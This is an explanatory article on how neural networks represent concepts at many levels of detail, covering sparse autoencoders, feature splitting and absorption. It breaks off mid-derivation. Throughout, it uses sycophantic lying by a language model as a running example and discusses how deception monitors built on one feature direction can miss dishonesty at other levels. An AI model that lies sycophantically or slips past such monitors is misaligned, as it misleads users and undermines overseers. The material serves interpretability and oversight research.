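# Concepts without a single natural scale, and how neural networks represent them

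## What does it mean for a concept to have a scale?

A concept is a property of inputs or behaviour that people can name, such as "dog" or "lying". People name things at many levels of detail. A beagle is also a dog and an animal, and the best word depends on what the speaker needs to tell apart. Neural networks also have to tell things apart, and interpretability researchers study the internal states that networks use to do this. These researchers often start from a concept and look for where a network represents it. For many concepts, that search is underspecified because nobody has said what level of detail to look for.

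Lying can be defined at several levels of generality. The broadest category is false statements of every kind, including honest mistakes. Lies are a narrower category, in which the speaker asserts something that it does not take to be true. Sycophantic lies, which please the listener, are narrower still, and a sycophantic lie about one physics question is even more specific. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a test set near the specific end of this range. They asked a language model multiple-choice questions from science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then repeated the questions with an invented biography of a user who has, say, a doctorate in the subject and believes that the answer is (A). If the model dropped its first answer for the user's, they counted a sycophantic lie. They paired each such case with one that had the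 same question and biography but a different preferred answer, and in which the model kept its first answer.

A model might have a single internal signal for falsehood that appears in all of these cases, or it might have separate signals, such as one for deferring to experts that has little to do with its signal for geographical errors. Ying and colleagues argue that models have both broad and narrow signals. This matters for monitoring a model for dishonesty, because a detector built for one level of generality may miss dishonesty at another.

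### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the study of lying, each activation has 8,192 entries.

The obvious guess is that each entry, or neuron, stands for one concept. Mostly it doesn't. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers look at directions in the space of activations instead, that is, at weighted combinations of neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the strong form of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, as a sum:

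$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation, each $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction for one concept, and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. The dot product of $h$ with $\phi_i$ roughly gives this strength, and adding a multiple of $\phi_i$ to $h$ changes the strength. A feature is a property as the network itself represents it.

Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, since some features are curves or surfaces rather than single directions. They also point out that a network may have reusable units of information that people have no word for, so its levels of detail may differ from ours. They warn that a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request may not be the model's only representation of refusal. Similarly, finding a good direction for "lying" doesn't show whether the model also has directions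 for broader or narrower concepts.

A space of 8,192 dimensions has at most 8,192 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra concepts by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, of which there are vastly more. Features stored this way interfere with each other. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, a feature present at strength 10 looks like the other feature at strength 1. This interference is tolerable when few features are present at once, but not when thousands are. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains that superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

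For large language models this is still a hypothesis. Neurons can mix concepts for other reasons, and Bricken and colleagues describe one. In their example, a network has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally likely situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network is right a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because mixing two situations gives the lower loss, training can favour units that match no sensible level of description, even without crowding.

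### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a huge stock, one can try to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations for this purpose. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained several on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. Their SAE has an encoder, which computes a number for each entry $i$ of a large learned dictionary:

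$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry is either silent or active to some degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active entries:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each dictionary entry is a latent, with a rule for when it fires ($w_i$ and $b_i$) and a direction that it adds ($d_i$). Many papers call latents "features", but the two can differ because a latent is part of the SAE and a feature is part of the network under study.

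Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for a sparser code. Researchers would prefer to minimize L0, the average number of latents active on one input. But L0 is a count, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't reduce it directly. The loss therefore penalizes the latents' total strength instead. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, an SAE could lower the penalty by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$, without making the code any sparser.

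Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, only about 12 million latents fired at all in a sample of ten million tokens, while about 65% never did.

The loss has no term for concepts or levels. The researcher chooses the number of latents and the value of $\lambda$, and training looks for the directions that reconstruct the activations with the lowest loss under those settings. When there are more latents, several narrower ones often replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting.

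### Probes and steering

To train a probe, a researcher gathers examples with and without a chosen label and fits a simple classifier to the model's activations. A linear probe learns a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ and scores each activation $x$ by $w \cdot x + b$. Researchers usually measure its success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. The labels determine the probe's level of detail. Labels that separate true statements from false ones produce a probe for truth in general, while labels that separate flattery from firmness produce a probe for something much narrower.

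A good score means that the information can be read out, but not that the network uses it. Steering is one way to check whether it does. The researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model runs and watches the output. Templeton and colleagues did this by holding single latents at artificial values. When they held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its natural maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. When they held a latent for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The narrow latent came from the largest dictionary and the broad one from the smallest. Both changed the output, so causal influence alone does not single out one level as the real one.

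### Four senses of scale

When researchers call one representation coarser than another, they may be referring to its generality, its extent, its frequency or the resolution of their own instrument.

Generality is the breadth of a concept in a taxonomy, so "animal" is more general than "dog". A taxonomy is seldom a simple tree, because a concept can have more than one parent. In the smallest Claude dictionary, one latent fires on famous tourist attractions, including the Golden Gate Bridge, and another fires on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, so the Golden Gate Bridge has two parents. A concept may also fit only partly under its parent. In one of Ying and colleagues' test sets, the prompts tell the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects falsehoods and a true statement counts as the lie. On that reading, some lies are not false statements, so lying does not fit entirely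 under falsehood in the hierarchy that runs from falsehood down to sycophancy.

Extent is how much of the input a concept takes up, which could be one token or a whole passage, a few pixels or the whole picture. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models track grammar and the meanings of single tokens, as well as properties that stay the same over long stretches of text, such as the topic, the speaker and the emotional tone.

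Frequency is how often a concept appears in the data, and it strongly affects what an SAE can show. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The chance that a dictionary had a latent for a concept rose above 50% once the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a dictionary would need roughly a billion live latents to be likely to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

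Resolution is a property of the tool used to examine a network. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, yet the largest sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Greenspan and colleagues distinguish a network's implicit cutoff, which is the finest structure it has learned given its data and finite resources, from an explicit cutoff, which a tool imposes, for example through dictionary size. They want explicit cutoffs to be consistent with implicit ones, but the SAE loss doesn't enforce this.

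A concept can be coarse by one of these four measures and fine by another. One latent in the small model of Bricken and colleagues fires on Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu, and can stay active through a whole run of text, so it is coarse in both generality and extent. But it is fine in frequency, because such text makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens (and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires). The English word "the" is the reverse case, a single short token that is far more common than all the Arabic, Farsi and Urdu in that dataset. Another latent fires on "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citation codes. This concept is very narrow, yet the latent fires on 0.02% of tokens, so it is only six or seven times rarer than Arabic script.

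Resolution also complicates the Arabic case. In the same dictionary of 4,096 latents, at least three besides the main one fire on Arabic and related scripts. One of them fires on the prefix "al-", where the main latent does not. A dictionary of a different size would divide Arabic text among its latents differently.

Bigger dictionaries do reach rarer concepts, but we need separate evidence to tell whether those concepts are also narrower in meaning and whether the network itself makes the distinctions. The common remark that bigger dictionaries contain finer concepts combines all three claims.

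### Separation of scales

Physicists have a precise way to ask whether levels of description can be kept apart. An engineer filling a gas tank needs to know the pressure and temperature but can ignore the individual molecules, because rearranging them doesn't change the gauge reading. In his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena*, Wilson (1982) gives fluid flow as the standard case, in which atomic-scale fluctuations average out and leave simple equations for the bulk fluid.

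Other systems have no single natural scale. If water and steam are kept at the boiling point while the pressure rises, their densities converge until, at a critical point of 218 atmospheres, the two are indistinguishable. Surface tension ordinarily makes small drops and bubbles unstable, but at the critical point it disappears, and drops and bubbles of every size mix, from visible ones down to the atomic scale. Those about a micron across scatter so much light that the fluid turns milky. *New Theory for Phase Transitions Awarded* (1982), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' press release for Wilson's prize, gives a typical range for such fluctuations, from centimetres to less than a millionth of a centimetre. No single size works for averaging, because slightly larger and smaller fluctuations matter as well. Wilson therefore averaged in steps, starting with the smallest fluctuations and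 carrying the effect of each step into the next, a method called the renormalization group.

Greenspan and colleagues propose a version for networks. First choose a coarse description, perhaps a modest set of features, and an observable $X$, some measurable behaviour such as the rate at which a model deceives its users. Whatever the coarse description leaves out counts as irrelevant detail. Scales separate if, given the coarse description, changes confined to the irrelevant detail cannot move $X$ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. They put the condition in words. In symbols, with $c$ for what the description keeps and $r$ for what it discards, it might read

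$$|X(c,\, r + \delta) - X(c,\, r)| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every permitted change } \delta$$

The word "every" makes this a strict requirement. A discarded detail that matters in only one in a million conversations could be the one that triggers the deception, so an average over typical inputs is not enough.

Whether the condition holds also depends on $X$. In their smallest dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which makes generic words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. A larger dictionary has a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning, which raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". We can probably discard the difference between these latents if $X$ is the chance that some noun comes next, but it is most of what matters if $X$ is which noun comes next.

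Researchers have yet to establish the bound. Greenspan and colleagues expect it to be shown for toy models and under restricted conditions before it is shown for realistic systems, and it is not yet known how much of the physics carries over.

The analogy is also limited, because a system can lack any gap between its levels and still be insensitive to a great deal of fine detail. Near the critical point of a phase transition, fluctuations of every size matter. Yet according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, most of the system's variables become redundant, and its behaviour depends essentially on its dimension and the dimension of its order parameter. Liquids, magnets and alloys therefore behave alike near that point, and what they are made of hardly matters.

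### A working definition

None of these works defines a concept that lacks a natural level, so this reference uses its own definition. A concept *spans scales without separation*, relative to an observable $X$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, if the network represents it at several levels of generality, no gap divides those levels, and changes in fine detail can alter $X$ by more than $\epsilon$ while the coarse description stays the same.

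To show that a network represents a concept at several levels, researchers need probes or latents at each level, and preferably steering too, since a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. There is no gap between levels if the network represents something at every point from broad to narrow, so that someone moving along that range has no obvious place to stop. This is the hardest part to establish, because three dictionaries of different sizes will yield latents at three degrees of fineness whatever the network's own levels are. To test sensitivity to detail, researchers need to intervene by holding the coarse part fixed, varying the rest, and measuring $X$.

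A concept can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a network may well represent both "dog" and "beagle", but if $X$ is whether a model recommends a vet for a limping pet, the breed will rarely make a difference, so "dog" is specific enough.

Whether lying passes them all is an empirical question, and the answer depends on a sensible choice of $X$. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, so $X$ has to be the behaviour itself, not the activation of a latent with "deception" in its label. Suppose a general direction for falsehood has the same value in two conversations, but the model gives in to a user who claims a doctorate and corrects one who doesn't. Whether the model lies then depends on a detail that the coarse description leaves out, and a monitor that reads only the general direction will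 not predict the difference. If no such detail ever changed the rate of lying by more than $\epsilon$, overseers could monitor the general direction and ignore the rest.

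## What happens to features as the dictionary grows?

A researcher can look for a network's levels of detail by training several sparse autoencoders on the same activations and changing only the number of latents. Researchers who have done this disagree about whether the narrow latents of a large dictionary are units the network uses or by-products of the method.

### Splitting in a one-layer model

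In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their clearest case of feature splitting involves base64, a scheme for writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 512 latents has one latent for base64, which seems to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 has three, and the dictionary of 16,384 has many more.

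Two of the three were easy to explain. One fires mostly on letters within base64 and the other on digits. Both raise the probability of mostly the same next tokens, but the digit latent gives far less weight to digits. This is because the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit token never follows a single-digit token.

The third latent had no obvious rule. The first clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Bricken and colleagues then decoded the strings that most strongly activated each latent. The third latent's strings contained readable text in ASCII, the standard code for keyboard characters, while the other two latents' strings did not. Probably no one would have thought to train a probe for that distinction in advance.

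These three latents don't form a tidy level below the original one, because letters and digits are properties of the current token, while the ASCII latent depends on what the string encodes. Splitting was also untidy for technical writing. The smallest dictionary has three latents for tokens in technical text, and Bricken and colleagues linked them to latents in larger dictionaries that fire on mostly the same tokens. The links didn't form a tree, because latents merged as well as split from one size to the next.

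### Frequency and coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

The same thing happens in a far bigger model. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million latents, two in the dictionary of 4 million, and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents for earthquakes in the same region of activation space. The nearest latents in the smallest dictionary are about something else. So a larger dictionary can add new subjects as well as split existing ones.

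How often a subject appears largely determines whether a dictionary includes it, and the cut-off frequency is roughly one divided by the number of live latents. To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

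Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple model of why frequency matters so much. Suppose that feature $i$ is either absent or present at strength 1, that it occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and that one latent is enough to rebuild it. Without a latent, the SAE incurs an error of 1 whenever the feature occurs. With one, it incurs only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. A latent for feature $i$ therefore lowers the average loss by

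$$p_i(1 - \lambda)$$

and the best use of $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most frequent features. Breadth of meaning appears nowhere in this expression. A larger dictionary reaches "beagle" after "dog" because people write about beagles less often, and it would reach a broad but rarely mentioned concept just as late.

The model assumes that each latent belongs to a single feature, which rules out composition. If some features are continuous, the SAE may use its extra latents to cover a common feature more finely and never represent the rare ones. Michaud and colleagues could not say whether this happens in real networks.

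The measurements also have a weakness, because the SAEs were trained on text much like Claude's own training text. A rare concept might lack a latent because the SAE was trained on too few examples of it or because Claude itself had hardly learned it. The first explanation fits the London boroughs better, since Claude had learned even those without a latent and could name tens of streets in many boroughs.

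A reconstruction can retain information about a concept even when the dictionary has no latent for it. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. Similarly, if a dictionary has no latent for a particular kind of lie, the model may still represent that kind, and the dictionary may still capture it through a combination of broader latents.

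### Stitching dictionaries together

The San Francisco and earthquake latents are single examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much is a finer version of a smaller one. It does this by moving latents from one SAE into another, a method called SAE stitching. The paper used eight SAEs of different sizes, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with the same text and sparsity penalty.

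| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error falls by more than half from the smallest to the largest, while L0 barely moves after the first few sizes.

For each latent in the larger SAE, Leask and colleagues first computed the cosine similarity between its direction and every direction in the smaller SAE, and kept the highest value. They called latents with a value below 0.7 novel, and those above 0.7 reconstruction latents, because the smaller SAE already had something similar.

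The second step is to add latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one. The stitched SAE rebuilds an activation as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i + \sum_{j \in L} g_j(x)\, e_j$$

where $S$ is the set of latents kept from the smaller SAE, $L$ is the set taken from the larger one, and $b$ is a weighted average of the two SAEs' offsets. Every latent still fires by its original rule. If a latent in $L$ captures something that $S$ lacks, the error should fall. If both sets contain a latent for the same thing, the sum counts it twice and the error should rise.

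This mostly held for the two smallest SAEs. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the work, Bussmann and Leask individually added each of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents to the 768-latent SAE. The error fell for 628 of the 657 novel latents and rose for 598 of the 879 reconstruction latents. The other 281 reconstruction latents lowered the error, so the threshold is much less reliable for reconstruction latents than for novel ones. They call the threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and 0.4 worked better for a pair of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

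SAEs differ much less than this by chance alone. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a counterpart above the threshold. The other 6% would count as novel, compared with 43% when the dictionary doubles from 768 to 1,536 latents.

One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE has no coarser version of this latent for a larger dictionary to refine. The closest latents there respond to words such as "suggest", "surely" and "protect", and none has a cosine similarity above about 0.35 with the novel one. When the phrase occurs, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.59, about twice the rise in the larger SAE.

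In the third step, reconstruction latents must replace similar latents in the smaller SAE, because adding them would count the same thing twice. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose cosine similarity was above 0.7. They then swapped each connected group as a unit, removing the smaller SAE's latents and inserting the larger SAE's. Often several narrow latents replace one broad one. For example, Bussmann and Leask report that a weekday latent in the smallest SAE becomes separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the SAE with 49,152 latents, and that the old direction lies close to the average of the new ones. In other groups, a latent from the larger SAE is linked to two or more latents in the smaller one, which simple splitting can't explain.

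Most swaps raise the error when tested one at a time, but almost all of them lower L0, so the larger SAE describes similar information with fewer active latents. When Leask and colleagues added all the novel latents and then made all the swaps, both steps reduced the error on average. For the first pair, adding all 657 novel latents cuts the error by almost 10%, from 2.72 to about 2.45. The larger SAE's own error is 2.22, so the swaps must supply roughly half of the improvement. The finer versions evidently carry some extra information as well as making the code sparser.

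Bussmann and Leask also left out the swaps, gathering only the novel latents from a series of increasingly large SAEs and then retraining the directions. With 40,214 latents, this hybrid reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304, but its code was much less sparse. A smaller hybrid with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. The comparison isn't quite fair, since an ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also have a lower error and a higher L0. Still, it suggests that many latents in a large dictionary serve to describe familiar material more sparsely.

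### Taking latents apart

If a narrow latent combines several simpler properties, its direction should be close to a sum of simpler directions. Leask and colleagues tested this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries, and it had to rebuild each direction from about four of only 2,304 meta-latents. An average meta-latent therefore contributes to about 85 latents, so it has to represent something that many of them share.

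The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilds that latent's direction from meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words that start with R, and a general meta-latent for activities. Some parts make less sense, such as those of the latent for the Android operating system, which include mobile phones and operating systems but also Californian cities.

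To check the decompositions on a larger scale, Leask and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini write a description of each latent and each meta-latent. They then showed it the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong answers were random latents, so "German", "famous" and "scientist" would be enough to tell a latent for Einstein from one for rugby. Including latents for other German physicists would have made the test harder.

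The meta-latents also resemble the latents of small, ordinary SAEs. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the reconstructions got only slightly worse. So one can approximate the latents of a large dictionary as sums of latents from a small one.

The meta-SAE's approximation accounts for 55.47% of the variance in the directions. If we treat a direction as an arrow of length 1, the part that the meta-latents capture has a length of about $\sqrt{0.55} \approx 0.74$. The part left over is nearly as long, at about $\sqrt{0.45} \approx 0.67$.

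The leftover could be further shared properties that didn't fit into about four active meta-latents or a dictionary of 2,304, noise from training the original SAE, or something particular to Einstein that can't be broken down further. "Famous German scientist" describes Max Planck equally well, so a network that distinguishes the two men must represent something more.

### Two readings of splitting

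Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would recover. Many of these features come in tight clusters, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with one blurred latent. On this reading, the eleven San Francisco latents are closer to the ideal set than the single one, and their directions are similar because the features they represent have similar effects. For instance, several features for full stops in different contexts would all make a space and a capital letter more likely to come next.

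Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues the opposite, that the true features are the simpler ones and the narrow latents are combinations of them. A network might have one direction for the word "the", another for mathematical prose and another for topology. An SAE with spare latents can assign one to the combination "the in topology", so that one latent fires instead of three. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one per colour and one per shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one per combination such as "blue square", can do so with only one active. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no new information. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, a theoretical paper from 2026, likewise derives splitting from the conditions for an optimal dictionary.

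Which reading is right affects how to monitor a model. Suppose a large dictionary has a latent for flattering a user who claims a doctorate. On the first reading, this latent is a unit of the network, and a small dictionary would merge it with similar features. On the second, it is a combination of features, perhaps flattery and academic credentials, and an overseer would do better to monitor flattery directly.

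Some of the evidence that seems to support the first reading fits both readings. Narrow latents predict different words, as the latents for "the" in mathematics and in machine learning did, so the model makes these distinctions. But the model would also make them if it simply added a direction for the subject to a direction for "the", since in a one-layer model the two directions' effects on the next token roughly add.

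Some coarse latents look like artefacts of small dictionaries. These latents fire on every instance of a single token, such as a P at the start of a word. Devoting neurons to this would help the network little, because it can learn which tokens usually follow a P by simpler means. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for P in different contexts, each with its own predictions about the next token.

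The strongest evidence for the second reading is the latents with several parents and the meta-SAE. If large dictionaries only sharpened blurred latents, it would be odd for one fine latent to resemble two or more coarse ones. But the Einstein decomposition is weaker evidence than it seems, because tight clusters of true features would also produce it. If the features for individual scientists point in similar directions, a small meta-SAE will save space by learning their shared direction, and its decomposition of each feature will include "scientist". The leftover 45% would be a better test. The second reading predicts that it will break into more shared parts or turn out to be noise, while the first predicts that it will contain whatever sets Einstein apart.

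The novel latents don't favour either reading, but they are evidence against one attractive consequence of the first, that a small dictionary could summarise a model's features by covering about the same range in less detail. Bricken and colleagues hoped for this, but the "make sure" latent shows that a small dictionary leaves out part of that range.

The first reading also implies that splitting should stop once a dictionary has a latent for every true feature. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests this on small networks that have to determine whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even, a task with a known, limited set of meaningful features. With a reasonable sparsity penalty, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty, it kept growing across every size tested, up to 16 times the width of the network's hidden layer. This counts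 slightly against Till's explanation that the pressure towards sparsity causes the unwanted latents. But nobody knows whether language, like this task, has a finite set of features.

Training loss can't settle the question either, because a larger dictionary can achieve a lower loss without having found any features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an artificial example in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two.

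### Training against composition

Till proposed testing this by penalizing latents that point in similar directions. If the true features are nearly perpendicular, the penalty should discourage combinations and barely hurt reconstruction. If the features come in clusters, it should make reconstruction much worse. One reader of the essay tried a version of this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with L0 almost unchanged. This mildly supports the view that the true features are nearly perpendicular, although it was a quick test and did not show that the new latents were simpler.

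Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, took the idea further by training an SAE and a meta-SAE together. The meta-SAE tries to rebuild each direction $d_i$ of the main SAE, producing an approximation $\hat{d}_i$, and the main SAE incurs a penalty of

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The penalty is close to 1 when the direction is easy to rebuild from shared parts and close to 0 when it is hard. The constant $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the direction gets harder to rebuild. The two SAEs take turns training, so the main SAE keeps moving its directions away from those the meta-SAE has learned to rebuild.

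Levinson compared the result with an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 Large. Both had 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64. In the best configuration, the average correlation between the firing of two latents fell by 7.5%, but the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Levinson also scored how well a written description of each latent helped a language model tell real examples from altered ones. The mean score rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, though only 51.6% of the latents did better than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE.

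The gains are modest, and the examples are more informative than the averages. The ordinary SAE has one latent for the word "too", while the jointly trained one has separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". It also has separate latents for "let" used to suggest something, change the subject or give permission. Levinson treats the Gemma 2 9B results as directional because the SAEs had not fully converged. In those results, "cookies" splits into baked and browser cookies, and "flash" gets a latent for Adobe's old software. Not all of these splits made the latents easier to describe. The original "too" latent scored 0.727, and its two replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

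These results complicate the second reading. In these cases, a penalty meant to break up composites produced narrower latents, when one might have expected broader ones. The latents it broke up joined different uses of the same word, whereas the Einstein latent joins properties that belong together. Levinson allows that Einstein may well deserve a dictionary entry. A stronger penalty backfired, raising the correlation between latents and increasing the reconstruction error by 13% to 20%. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data. Bricken and colleagues would expect much the same of clustered features.

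The two SAEs divided "too" and "let" differently because they were trained with different losses. Dictionary size cannot explain the difference, since both had the same number of latents and the same L0.

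## Why do sparse dictionaries split and hide concepts?

Levinson's comparison shows that changing the loss can change the boundaries between latents. So a concept may look broad or narrow in a dictionary because of the loss rather than the network. Researchers can investigate this with toy problems, where they choose the true features and compare them with the latents an SAE learns.

### Why combinations are cheap

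In the example from Leask and colleagues, an SAE can describe three colours and three shapes with either six separate latents or nine combined ones. Suppose that every input has exactly one colour and one shape. If the six properties have perpendicular directions of length 1, the activation for a blue square is

$$x = c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$$

The six separate latents rebuild this perfectly with two active at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$.

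Among the nine combined latents, the one for blue squares adds the whole of $c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$ at once, and it can fire by the rule

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}) \cdot x - 1\big)$$

For a blue square the dot product is 2, so the latent fires at strength 1. For a blue circle or a red square the dot product is 1, and the latent does not fire. The reconstruction is again perfect, but it now uses only one latent. Its direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. The loss has fallen by $0.59\lambda$ per input, although the network is the same.

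Six latents could cover only six of the nine combinations, so a small SAE does better with separate colours and shapes. The number of latents needed for combinations also grows much faster. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, an SAE needs 400 latents to cover every combination, but only 40 to represent colours and shapes separately. A researcher who trained SAEs of increasing size on this network would therefore see narrow concepts replace broad ones, and might conclude that the network had narrow concepts all along.

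Combined latents don't always give a lower loss than separate ones. A combined latent adds its two parts in a fixed proportion, so it can't rebuild an activation in which the blue is faint and the square is strong. Even where the combined code does have the lower loss, that is little evidence of how the network uses the combination. The vector for a blue square is the same whether later layers use it as two properties or as one, and an SAE trained on a single layer receives only the vector. Common combinations may also take up latents that rarer features need, a problem Till raises in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*.

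SAEs can even split a concept that has no finer levels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a book to someone, where the correct next word is "Mary". The model represents which of the two names came first, a property with only two possible values. Yet SAEs trained on activations from such sentences tended to use far more than two latents for it, without a clear meaning for each. When two properties both mattered for the task but one was slightly stronger in the activations, the SAEs also tended to learn only the stronger one. Makelov and colleagues reproduced both effects in toy models, so neither seems specific to these sentences.

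### How a child silences its parent

Colour and shape are independent, but a parent and its child are not, since the parent applies whenever the child does. Suppose that the parent is "starts with S", the child is the word "short", and the child makes up 10% of the parent's cases. If each has its own latent and both fire when they should, the average number of active latents per parent case is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$$

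Now change the child latent so that it adds the parent's direction as well as its own, and let the parent latent stay silent whenever the child latent fires. Every case then needs just one latent:

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.0$$

Both codes reconstruct every activation perfectly, but in the second, the parent latent misses 10% of the cases where the parent concept applies. The reconstruction error doesn't reveal these misses. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this problem "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

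They also proved that the sparsity penalty keeps falling as absorption increases. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the parent and the child, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption). The parent latent has encoder direction $p - \delta c$ and decoder direction $p$. The child latent has encoder direction $c$ and decoder direction $c + \delta p$.

If only the parent is present, the activation is $p$. The parent latent fires at strength 1, the child latent is silent, and the reconstruction is exact. If both are present, the activation is $p + c$. The parent latent now fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1, which gives

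$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The error is therefore zero whatever the value of $\delta$. The average total strength, which the penalty acts on, is

$$0.9 + 0.1\,(2 - \delta) = 1.1 - 0.1\,\delta$$

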